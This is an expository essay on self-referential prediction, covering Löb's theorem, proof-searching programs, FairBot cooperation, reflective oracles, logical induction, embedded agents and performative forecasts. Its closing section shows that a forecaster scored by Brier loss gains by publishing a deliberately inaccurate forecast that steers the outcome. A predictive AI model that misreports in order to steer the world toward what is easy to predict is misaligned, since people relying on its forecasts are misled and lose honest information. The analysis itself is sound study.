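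A designer can avoid this problem by building the machine to display an error message in reply to every mathematical question. The machine can then correctly predict that it will display an error message, because its reply is always the same. The always-yes box is right about itself for the same reason. The argument therefore shows at most that a machine cannot foresee the results of an open-ended mathematical inquiry.

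### Proving an output instead of running to it

A program can establish facts about its own behaviour without running itself, by searching for a proof. Proofs are finite texts that a program can check mechanically, so it can go through all possible texts in order of length and stop at the first correct proof of the claim in question. The usual system for such proofs is Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so Peano Arithmetic can express claims about what programs output and about what Peano Arithmetic itself can prove.

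Fenner uses such a search to derive Gödel's theorem. His machine searches for a proof, in a formal system, that it will run forever, and halts if it finds one. If such a proof existed, the machine would find it and halt, so the proof's conclusion would be false. Therefore, if the system proves only true statements, no such proof exists, and it is true that the machine runs forever but the system cannot prove it.

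Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952, Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence equivalent to its own provability. In *The Henkin Sentence*, Halbach and Visser trace how his question, published in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, led to a new branch of logic that studies provability. Henkin's sentence looks like the truth-teller, because it is true if provable and false if not, and neither supposition leads to an obvious contradiction.

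Löb (1955) proved in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* that Henkin's sentence is provable. The general result, now known as Löb's theorem, is that if Peano Arithmetic proves "if p is provable, then p", then it proves p. Henkin's sentence meets this condition because it is equivalent to its own provability.

Löb's theorem is surprising because "if p is provable, then p" seems harmless for any statement p. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, as an example. Most people would accept that if the hypothesis is provable, then it is true. But if Peano Arithmetic could prove that conditional, it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. Peano Arithmetic can prove "if p is provable, then p" only for statements p that it can prove anyway.

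### The program that looks for a proof of "yes"

A program L can be written to search for a proof that L outputs yes. If it finds one, it outputs yes. Otherwise it searches forever. *Löb's theorem and computer programs* (Sevilla Molina, 2016) describes a search procedure of this kind, which tries the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on until one encodes a proof of the given statement.

Two possibilities seem consistent. If there is a proof that L outputs yes, L finds it and outputs yes. If there is no such proof, L never outputs anything, which contradicts no proof. The second possibility appears more natural, since L's output seems to depend on L having already produced it.

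L outputs yes. Let Y be the statement "L outputs yes". L's code guarantees that if Y has a proof in Peano Arithmetic, L finds it and outputs yes. This fact about the code is itself provable in Peano Arithmetic, so Peano Arithmetic proves "if Y is provable, then Y". By Löb's theorem, it also proves Y, so L finds a proof and outputs yes.

Because this can feel like a trick, it is worth going through the proof of Löb's theorem for this case. It needs the diagonal lemma, the counterpart of the recursion theorem for sentences, which provides a sentence B that is equivalent to "if B is provable, then Y". The rest can be carried out inside Peano Arithmetic:

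1. Suppose that B is provable. Then "if B is provable, then Y" is provable too, because it is equivalent to B.
2. If B has a proof, checking that proof is a finite calculation. So "B is provable" is itself provable.
3. Putting steps 1 and 2 together, Y is provable. So if B is provable, then Y is provable.
4. By L's code, if Y is provable, then Y.
5. So if B is provable, then Y.
6. Step 5 is exactly the statement to which B is equivalent, so we have now proved B.
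7. Since we have a proof of B, B is provable.
8. By steps 5 and 7, Y.

Nowhere does the argument assume that L outputs yes. The only fact about L that it uses is in step 4.

Yanofsky presents a similar argument that leaves out provability. It uses a sentence C equivalent to "if C, then A", where A can be any sentence. If C is true, then "if C, then A" is also true, so A is true. This establishes "if C, then A" without assuming C. Since that is equivalent to C, C is true, and therefore A is too. The argument would prove every sentence, and Yanofsky counts it among the paradoxes that remain. The proof about L avoids this problem because the diagonal lemma supplies only sentences about the codes of sentences. Peano Arithmetic has a formula for "the sentence with this code is provable", but by Alfred Tarski's theorem it has none for "the sentence with this code is true".

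L also differs in this respect from the plain truth-teller, "This sentence is true." That sentence is equivalent to itself, which doesn't determine whether it is true. L's output depends on whether a certain finite text exists, which the rules of arithmetic settle.

L's answer is still uninformative about anything else. If the programmer replaces "yes" with "no" throughout the code, the new program outputs no, by the same argument. So the programmer has chosen the answer, as with the default in truncated self-simulation. A truncated simulator with the default no would answer no to "Will you output yes?", while L answers yes. Both are right, though only L has a proof that its answer is correct.

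When a program searches for several proofs in turn, the order of the searches determines which output it returns. *AI cooperation in practice*, a write-up by the pseudonymous Cousin it, describes a program that searches for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3, and it returns 0 if all three searches fail. The program ends up returning 1. The same argument does not work for 2, because the program would return 2 only if it found a proof that it returns 2 and its earlier search for 1 had failed.

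### Searches with a limit

Cousin it's program only searches for proofs up to a certain length, as any practical program must. This complicates the argument, because a proof that B is provable may be longer than the proof of B, and every such step uses up some of the allowed length. Cousin it works through twelve steps with six increasing length limits. A commenter on the original post of *AI cooperation in practice* asked whether those limits might always exceed the total allowed length, however large it was.

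Critch settled the question with a version of Löb's theorem for bounded searches, measuring proof length in characters. Roughly, suppose the system proves, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof shorter than a limit that grows with k faster than a certain minimum rate. Then the system proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. A search succeeds if its limit is high enough, but finds nothing if the limit is very low.

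Critch put a version of the puzzle to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists without giving hints, and reports that all of them got it wrong at first, as he did. Several commenters on the original post also expected the program to return 0. One argued that to return 1 the program must first determine whether it will return 1, and so on in an infinite regress. This would be true of a program that runs itself, but L only checks texts, and a short text can prove something about a very long run without reproducing it.

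Another comment on the post leads to an example in which a program faces a self-confirming or a contrarian question, depending on its opponent. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the program follows the rule "cooperate if and only if our choices match". If the opponent always cooperates, the question is self-confirming because either choice satisfies the rule. If the opponent always defects, neither choice satisfies it. Cooperating makes the choices differ, so the program should have defected, while defecting makes them match, so it should have cooperated.

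Suppose the program cooperates if it finds a proof, within its length limit, that its choice will match its opponent's, and defects otherwise. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it cooperates, by Löb's theorem. Against an opponent that always defects, finding a proof would make the program cooperate, so the proved statement would be false. If the proof system proves only truths, no such proof exists within the limit, and the program defects.

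The choices then match, but the program had no proof that they would. Writing out the whole failed search step by step gives a longer proof, so anyone with a higher limit can predict the program correctly. Yanofsky describes statements discovered by the logician Rohit Parikh that have the same property. The statement "I have no proof shorter than n" is true and has only long proofs, but there is a short proof that it can be proved.

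Critch gave his colleagues a puzzle about two programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his version, both players get 2 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. Defecting gains a player 1 point and reduces the other's score by 2. His program FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within a set length limit, that the opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots play each other, each seems unable to cooperate until the other does, but both cooperate if their limits are large enough.

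A simpler program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a changed comment in the code would be enough to make it defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the logic of provability to construct agents that don't need identical code and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Those agents were idealised and not computable, and Critch's bounded theorem extended the result to programs that halt. (Proofs can also mislead an agent that searches for them in order to choose its own action.)

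The searches are far too long for any computer to finish. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,699 texts of 1,000 characters, and a brute-force search would have to try them all before any longer text. One commenter on the original post suggested that the two programs exchange proofs, so that each would only have to check a proof instead of finding one.

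## Probabilistic reasoners that include themselves among the things they predict

A probabilistic reasoner can always give an answer because it spreads its belief over many hypotheses, whereas a program that searches for proofs can't answer until it finds one. Some of the reasoner's hypotheses can describe a world that contains the reasoner, but only if the set of hypotheses is large enough to include it. The best-known ideal method of prediction has trouble meeting this condition.

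### What Solomonoff induction leaves out

That method is Solomonoff induction, whose basic idea Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It predicts a sequence of bits by treating every program that prints bits as a hypothesis about the sequence's source. A hypothesis starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit in its shortest description, so simple programs count for more. After each observed bit, the method multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that bit. Its next prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. Suppose one hypothesis is that the bits alternate and another is that they come from a fair coin. Ten alternating bits leave the first weight unchanged and divide the second by 1,024.

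The method works well if the true source is among the hypotheses with positive weight, a condition called a grain of truth. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, restate the standard guarantee that if the true source starts with weight w, the expected prediction loss over all time is at most log(1/w). With base-2 logarithms, this bound is 100 bits for a source with a 100-bit description.

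A source could always output whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. Each bit then had a predicted probability of at most 1/2, so the predictor gave the first n bits together a probability of at most 1/2^n. If some hypothesis with starting weight w had predicted this sequence with certainty, the predictor would have given those n bits a probability of at least w. For large n, 1/2^n is smaller than w, so no such hypothesis exists. The source is easy to describe, but no program can produce its output, and the predictor never gets better at predicting it.

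In its usual version, Solomonoff induction is one of its own hypotheses. The hypotheses are all the distributions that a program can approximate from below, by printing estimates that rise towards the right value without revealing how close they are. Solomonoff induction is a weighted average of these distributions, and Meulemans and colleagues note that this average is itself a distribution of the same kind. Solomonoff induction is often said to be excluded from its own hypotheses because it is uncomputable, which is true if the hypotheses are limited to computable probability distributions.

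A system that acts on the predictions falls outside the class. Examples are the contrary source and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward under a similar weighted average. AIXI has to compare predictions, and if two estimates can both still rise, a program may never determine which of the true values is larger. So none of AIXI's hypotheses correctly describes a world containing another AIXI.

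Adding the missing agents by hand doesn't work. Suppose Max and Agnes are now two such agents playing a game, and Max's hypotheses about Agnes don't include the strategy she uses. If someone adds it to his list, his predictions change, and his best strategy may change too. His new strategy may be missing from Agnes's list, and adding it there may change her best strategy. The list has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the agents who reason with it.

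### An oracle for machines that consult it

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game Matching Pennies to show that more computing power would not solve this problem. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited time, and each knows the other's code. If each could predict the other's choice, the losing player would switch, so no pair of choices is consistent. If each runs the other's code to find out what it will choose, both run forever.

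A machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program eventually stops, can predict ordinary programs, but it still can't in general predict other machines that use one.

Fallenstein and colleagues propose a different imaginary device, a reflective oracle. A machine gives it a machine M and a threshold p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. For machines that are certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the rules are:

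- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

In the third case, both answers are correct if "yes" means "at least p" and "no" means "at most p". The odds of each answer stay the same every time a machine makes the same query, but the answers are independent of one another.

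These yes/no answers are enough to find any machine's probability by bisection. Ten questions narrow it to an interval less than a thousandth wide.

### Two machines that ask about themselves

By the recursion theorem, a machine can query the oracle about its own code. The contrary machine queries whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The copying machine makes the same query about itself, but outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the contrary machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, and the copying machine outputs 1 with probability x.

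| Oracle's chance of yes | Contrary machine outputs 1 | Do the rules allow it? | Copying machine outputs 1 | Do the rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | yes |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | no | 1/4 | no |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | yes | 1/2 | yes |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | no | 3/4 | no |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | yes |

For the contrary machine, any x below 1/2 makes the output 1 more likely than not, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Any x above 1/2 would require it to answer no every time, so the only solution is x = 1/2. The copying machine has three solutions, 0, 1/2 and 1, because an x strictly between 0 and 1 is allowed only if the machine's probability of outputting 1 equals the threshold. With another threshold p between 0 and 1, the solutions would be 0, p and 1.

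The oracle need not answer yes and no with equal probability. Suppose a machine asks the oracle twice whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and outputs 1 only if both answers are no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x each time, the machine outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)². This again has to equal 1/2, so x is about 0.29.

The contrary machine resembles the lamp that lights exactly when the reported probability is below 1/2. No report about that lamp is correct, but the oracle has a permitted answer for the machine, because the lamp responds to the reported number itself, while the machine receives only a single random answer and not the probability x behind it. A machine that could read x exactly, and output 1 whenever x was below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, would leave the oracle without a permitted answer. Asking any fixed number of questions, however large, can't produce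 this behavior, because the machine's probability of outputting 1 is then a polynomial in x, which has no jumps.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The proof relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to functions whose values are sets. Such a function gives each point a set of permitted responses, and the theorem guarantees that some point is among its own. Apart from a condition on the space of points, the theorem requires every set to be non-empty and convex, meaning that the set contains the line segment between any two of its members. The function must also have a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of points and a sequence of their permitted responses both converge, the limit of the responses is permitted at the limit of the points.

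A modified version of the lamp illustrates the theorem in one dimension. The lamp's response function jumps over the diagonal at 1/2. If we allow any probability from 0 to 1 at exactly that point, a vertical line fills the gap and crosses the diagonal. The oracle's freedom to randomise at equality corresponds to that vertical line.

Fallenstein and colleagues apply the theorem to two infinite lists. One gives the oracle's chance of answering yes to each question, and the other gives each machine a value, meant to be its probability of outputting 1. From any pair of lists, two rules produce the permitted new ones:

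1. If a machine's value is above the threshold in a question, the oracle's new chance of yes is 1. If it is below, the new chance is 0. If they are equal, any chance is permitted.
2. A machine's new value is the old value of whatever it becomes after one step of computation. If the step is a coin toss or a question to the oracle, the new value is the average over the two possible results, weighted by their chances. A machine that halts with output 1 or 0 has that number as its value.

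An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some pair of lists is among its own permitted successors, because each pair's permitted successors form a convex set and the map from pairs to these sets has a closed graph. Applying rule 2 step by step shows that, in such a pair, the value of every machine that is certain to halt with output 0 or 1 equals its actual probability of outputting 1. By rule 1, the oracle is then reflective.

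The theorem does not give a way to find the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game whose equilibria give the oracle's odds for a finite collection of questions, provided the machines in those questions ask only about one another, and only a limited number of times. Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that a program can approximate at least one version of the full oracle. The program's estimates converge, but nobody can tell from the estimates when they are close to the correct odds.

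### Too many oracles

A constant oracle would not be reflective. The definition covers machines that print 1 without consulting the oracle and machines that print 0 without consulting it. An oracle that always answers yes, always answers no or always tosses a coin violates the definition for at least one of these machines.

The anchor doesn't constrain the copying machine, whose probability depends only on the oracle's answer. Suppose there are 100 copying machines that differ only in a comment in their code. We can choose 0, 1/2 or 1 for each one separately, and by a stronger form of the existence theorem, some oracle keeps these choices and follows the rules on all other questions. So there are at least 3^100 reflective oracles, about 5 × 10^47. Randomising can create a solution where none existed, but it doesn't reduce the number of solutions when there are many.

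The same surplus appears in games. Fallenstein and colleagues build agents that choose an action by asking the oracle a single question. Suppose action 0 earns $20, action 1 earns $15, and the agent values these at 1 and 0.75. An auxiliary machine subtracts the value of action 0 from the value of action 1, adds 1 and halves the result, so it outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The agent asks whether this probability is above 1/2, receives the answer no and takes action 0.

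Suppose two such agents play a game in which each receives 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. If the second agent takes action 1 with probability s, the first agent's auxiliary machine also outputs 1 with probability s. Each agent therefore asks whether the other is more likely than not to take action 1, then takes the other's more likely action. This is equivalent to the copying machine split between two agents, and it has the same three solutions: both take action 0, both take action 1, or each tosses a fair coin. In Matching Pennies, one agent wants to match and the other wants to differ, so the only solution is for both to toss a fair coin.

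These solutions are the games' Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. They present this as a foundation for game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world. The result explains why the agents play an equilibrium but not why they play a particular one, because that depends on the oracle, which the theory takes as given.

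A program that only runs itself never halts, so it has no output, and Kleene's method leaves it undefined. The extended version of reflective oracles covers programs that never halt, and such an oracle treats this one as if it had some probability of outputting 1. That probability can be any number from 0 to 1.

### Beliefs as market prices

No computer can implement a complete reflective oracle. Logical induction starts instead with a reasoner that a computer can run. This reasoner is uncertain even about mathematical facts that it hasn't had time to prove. For example, it might assign a probability of 10 per cent to a very distant digit of π being 7 until it calculates that digit.

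*Logical Induction* (2016) treats such probabilities as prices. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence on a given day is the share's price that day. A deductive process proves more theorems over time. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the current prices. It exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

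*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines the logical induction criterion, which a market meets if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time exploits it. For every deductive process, some computable market meets the criterion. A market that priced every share at 50 cents forever would fail, because a trader could keep buying shares in sentences that the deductive process had just proved.

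Traders see the current prices before they trade, and those prices depend on what the traders want to buy. This is another circular equation, and it can lack a solution. *Logical Induction* gives the example of the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If the traders buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, no price balances the market.

The remedy is to require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. If the traders together want to buy 10 × (0.5 − price) shares, their demand falls smoothly from 5 shares at $0 to −5 at $1 and is zero at $0.50. *Logical Induction* credits this continuity condition with protecting the market from the classic paradoxes of self-reference, and conjectures that other reasoners with limited powers of deduction could use the same method.

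The argument extends to any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1. Each day n has its own sentence, "the price of this sentence on day n is below p", and the prices of these sentences tend to p. If the price were more than a cent below p on infinitely many days, the sentence for each of those days would be true. A trader could buy one share, wait until the deductive process proves the sentence, collect a profit of more than 1 − p dollars and then look for the next such day. It would never have more than one share at risk, and its profits would grow without limit. If the price were more than a cent above p on infinitely many days, a trader could profit similarly by selling shares. The same reasoning applies to any margin smaller than a cent.

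On any given day, however, the sentence is either true or false. With hindsight the right price was $1 or nothing, so a price close to p is wrong. The response function is 1 below p and 0 from p upward, so it still has no fixed point. A logical inductor meets the weaker requirement that nobody can make unlimited money from its errors. A trader would like to buy whenever the price is slightly below p, but a strategy that changes continuously with the price and sells just above p can buy very little just below it.

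### What the market leaves open

The self-confirming counterpart is the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is at least p". If the price is $1 every day, the sentences are all true and every share pays what it cost. If the price is $0 every day, the sentences are all false and the shares, which cost nothing, are worth nothing. No trader profits in either case, so both sets of prices satisfy the criterion as far as bets on these sentences go.

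It does rule out most prices in between. Suppose p is 50 cents. A steady price of 90 cents makes the sentences true, so a trader can keep buying for 90 cents what will pay $1. A steady price of 20 cents makes them false, so a trader can keep selling for 20 cents what will pay nothing. Prices very close to p might still be possible if they crossed it without a pattern that traders could use. That leaves 0, p and 1 as candidates, the same three numbers as for the copying machine.

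What decides among them is the way the market works in detail, including how much money each trader starts with. A rich trader who was willing to pay up to 95 cents could push the price above 50 cents, which would make the sentence true and the purchase profitable. A rich seller could do the opposite. The criterion has no objection to either, and it includes no preference for the more useful or more desirable self-fulfilling belief. (An agent that can choose among such beliefs needs a further rule for choosing the best one.)

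### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective oracles and logical inductors answer questions, including some about themselves. Meulemans and colleagues put the predictor inside an agent. AIXI predicts what it will observe after each action it might take, but not which action it will take. In their theory, each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates the whole history of the agent's alternating actions and observations.

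The agent keeps a weighted average over these universes, as in Solomonoff induction, and updates the weights after its own actions as well as after its observations. The average gives both the probability of the agent's next action given the history so far, which serves as its self-model, and the probability of the next observation given the history and that action. Computing these probabilities is not circular, because each prediction depends only on what has already happened.

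The circularity returns when we ask whether the predictions are right, because the true universe includes the agent, and the agent's behaviour depends on its starting weights. Different weights can therefore produce a different universe to predict. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the average gives a grain of truth to the universe that actually results, its predictions of actions and observations converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

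Meulemans and colleagues also prove that suitable sets of universes exist. One construction uses a reflective oracle. The other uses an oracle that answers questions about the weighted average, such as whether the next bit is 1 with probability above p. The average covers machines that consult this same oracle, so its definition is circular too, and the existence of a solution again needs a proof. They call the result a reflective universal inductor and leave open whether it is unique for given starting weights.

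A reflective oracle can assign arbitrary probabilities to the missing outputs of programs that run forever. The reflective universal inductor gives these outputs no weight, but all agents that use it must share the same starting weights. A limit on the number of questions per action also prevents these agents from planning exactly over an unlimited future, so they can only plan a finite number of steps ahead, although this number may grow with time.

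Several groups worked on these problems at about the same time. Meulemans and colleagues report that Wyeth and Hutter (2025) also studied an agent with a single prediction for actions and observations, but over the usual Solomonoff hypotheses. That agent lies outside the class of hypotheses it considers, and it fails to learn some sequences designed to defeat it. An earlier agent, Self-AIXI, predicted its own actions but kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world.

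### What uncertainty about oneself adds

If beliefs about oneself are separate from beliefs about the world, learning what one does reveals nothing about anyone else. Joint hypotheses allow a connection. Suppose an agent is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that may be a copy of itself. The payoffs are those of Critch's puzzle, so a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 points and the cooperator gets nothing. Give the four possible universes these weights:

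| Agent's action | Other player's action | Weight if the two are connected | Weight if they are separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| cooperate | defect | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| defect | cooperate | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| defect | defect | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Before acting, the agent gives the other player a 50 per cent chance of cooperating in both columns. With the connected weights, conditioning on its own cooperation raises that chance to 80 per cent, and conditioning on its own defection lowers it to 20 per cent. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points and defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. With the separate weights, cooperating is worth 1 point and defecting is worth 2, so the agent defects.

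In this example, the agent's action is evidence about which universe the agent is in, but it does not cause the other player's action. Meulemans and colleagues defend using the action as evidence by arguing that the agent deliberates within the universe rather than intervening from outside. Their opponents in decision theory would count only what the action causes and recommend defection whatever the weights.

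A connection can also improve predictions. If both players cooperate, the total loss is guaranteed to be at most log₂(1/0.4), about 1.3 bits, with the connected weights and at most 2 bits with the separate ones. If the agent cooperates and the other player defects, the limit with the connected weights is higher, at 3.3 bits. The connected prediction's loss can't be larger than the separate prediction's when averaged over the universes using the connected weights. This is weak evidence for the connected prediction, because it assumes that the connected weights are the right ones for averaging.

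Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses justifies the connection between agents and environments. The description of a universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit program needs to include the program only once, with an instruction to use it twice, while describing two unrelated programs of that length may take 2,000 bits. They prove that Solomonoff weights always connect some agents and environments in this way, and that the strength of the connection has no upper limit.

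The self-model can also reduce the amount of planning an agent has to do. An agent that plans over an unlimited future ignores its self-model when it compares actions, because it works out all its later choices afresh. An agent can use less computation by planning one step ahead and using the self-model to predict its later choices. Once the self-model has learned that the agent always plans one step ahead, planning one step beyond that amounts to planning two steps, and so on. But the depth of planning need not grow without limit. Earlier work on Self-AIXI had conjectured that the condition needed for unlimited growth holds in all but exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues found a counterexample with Solomonoff weights, in which an agent with a fixed planning depth never reaches the best policy according to its own beliefs, although its hypotheses include the truth.

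### A constant agent that is never surprised

When an agent predicts its own actions, a trivial constant solution can take the form of constant behaviour. For example, an agent might have two buttons. The left one gives 0.1 points per press. The right one would give 1 point, but the agent believes that pressing it even once would end all rewards forever. The agent therefore always presses left, which is the best choice given its beliefs, and correctly predicts both that it will press left and that it will receive 0.1 points.

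Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every environment and every set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make each policy the best response and that nothing the agents observe will contradict. Accurate self-prediction therefore places no limit on what an agent does. Its false beliefs concern only actions it never takes, so it never tests its predictions of itself or of its observations in those cases.

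Beliefs that connect the agent to its world can make the trap worse. An agent may take pressing the right button as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. The obvious remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking actions that look bad to find out whether they are. Thompson sampling does this by picking a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acting for a while as if it were true. This has overcome the problem for agents whose beliefs about themselves and their world are separate, but random exploration is dangerous in a world where some actions do permanent damage. Meulemans and colleagues leave extending Thompson sampling to their own agents for future work.

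### Do ideal reasoners matter?

None of these constructions is a practical design. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues and the oracle they consult are uncomputable. A logical inductor is computable, but the logical induction criterion constrains only its long-run behavior. Any trader's gains over the first million days are finite, so a market could still satisfy the criterion if it priced every share at 50 cents for a million days before it began to learn. Someone who wants to know how a real predictor will behave in the near term might reasonably ignore all three.

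Fallenstein and colleagues accept that real agents have limited resources, but reply that the perfect reasoner is a manageable first approximation, which statistics, economics and computer science already rely on. An ideal agent inside its environment can also help separate failures caused by limited computation from those caused by being part of the world one predicts. This argument is persuasive about the number of solutions, because the copying machine has three even though the oracle has unlimited power, so a faster computer would not have reduced them to one.

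The defence is weaker for the theory's promise of convergence, which depends on the hypotheses including the truth (the "grain of truth" condition). Meulemans and colleagues concede that any practical approximation will probably fail this condition. They note a similarity to neural networks trained on the behaviour of interacting agents, which return a prediction without simulating an endless series of agents predicting one another. But they leave open whether the benefits shrink gradually or disappear when the hypotheses leave out the truth and the updates are inexact.

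They also note that all the agents have to consult the same oracle, a limitation that more computation would not remove. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each will keep to the left if the other is likely to do so. One consults a reflective oracle that predicts everyone will keep left, and the other consults one that predicts everyone will keep right. The drivers collide even though both oracles satisfy all the rules.

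## Published forecasts that change what they forecast

When voters react to polls, a pollster must solve a fixed-point equation to forecast the vote correctly. Suppose a candidate would win 52 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to back a winner, so the candidate gains 0.2 points for every point the published forecast is above 50. If the pollster publishes 52, the result is 52.4. The correct forecast, which accounts for its own effect on the vote, is 52.5, because 52 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 52.5. If voters instead rally to the underdog at the same rate, the correct forecast is about 51.7.

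### Morgenstern's claim and the replies of 1954

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that made it wrong (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, 2023).

Two papers of 1954 reached the opposite conclusion. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied forecasts of prices, and Herbert Simon studied forecasts of elections. Both found that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, which follows from Brouwer's theorem. (A vote share really moves in steps of one vote, but steps that small hardly matter.)

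Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present these papers as a counterpoint to Morgenstern, although he may not have been the papers' immediate target. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes them as a response to the debate that the sociologist Robert Merton started in 1948 with his work on self-fulfilling prophecies. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) notes that Simon said he had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek.

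Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which have no effect because nobody else sees them. They concluded that the main difficulty in forecasting social events is getting the private forecast right. Palacio-Vera objects that a public forecaster must also know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half as many voters react to the poll, the correct figure is 52.2, and a pollster who publishes 52.5 gets a result of 52.25.

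The effect of publishing a forecast depends on how its readers respond. Palacio-Vera models two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, people's expectations settle after a few errors, and a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker, the outcome depends on what people expect, so a forecaster whom everyone believes can make a correct public forecast even when a correct private one is impossible.

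The assumption of continuity has also drawn criticism. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) still held that at least one correct forecast exists in most self-defeating cases.

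Perdomo shows that if a forecaster randomises, the response function need not be continuous. For example, no single report is correct for the lamp that lights exactly when the report is below 1/2, but the forecaster can toss a coin to choose between reporting 0.499 and 0.501. The lamp lights only after 0.499, so it lights half the time, which matches the average forecast. Each report is badly wrong on its own, but a test that treats nearly equal reports nearly alike can't detect this. Perdomo proves that efficient algorithms can find randomised forecasts that pass a chosen collection of tests, however irregular the response function is.

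### Paying for accuracy

A correct forecast may exist and the forecaster may know it, but that doesn't mean the forecaster will publish it. The usual way to reward honesty is a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best by reporting their true probability, provided that the report doesn't affect the outcome. One such rule is the Brier loss. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and squares the difference between the outcome and the report. If the forecaster reports p and the true probability is q, the expected loss is

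q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q.

If an event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the error in the report. The second is the uncertainty of the event, which is 1/4 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain event. If q is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the first term, and the best report is p = q. If the report influences q, the forecaster can also reduce the second term by choosing a report that makes the event more predictable.

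To see how the two terms trade off, let the event respond to the report according to

q = kp + (1 − k)0.6.

When k = 0, this is an ordinary question with the answer 0.6. When k = 1, q = p, so the question is purely self-confirming. For every k below 1, the only fixed point is 0.6, where the loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Suppose k = 0.25. Substituting q = 0.25p + 0.45 into the loss gives 0.5p² − 0.65p + 0.45, which is smallest at p = 0.65. The true probability then becomes 0.6125 and the loss is 0.23875, slightly less than the 0.24 from publishing the accurate forecast, p = 0.6. The forecaster therefore scores better by publishing 0.65, despite knowing that it is too high.

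Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce such a loss: learning, which fits present conditions better, and steering, which moves the world to where it is easier to predict. Raising the report from 0.6 to 0.65 would increase the loss by 0.0025 if the true probability stayed at 0.6. But the higher report also moves the probability to 0.6125, which lowers the loss by 0.00375, for a net reduction of 0.00125.

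| k | Best report | True probability after it | Loss | Loss at the fixed point 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.6125 | 0.23875 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.232 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | same as the report | 0 | 0.24 |

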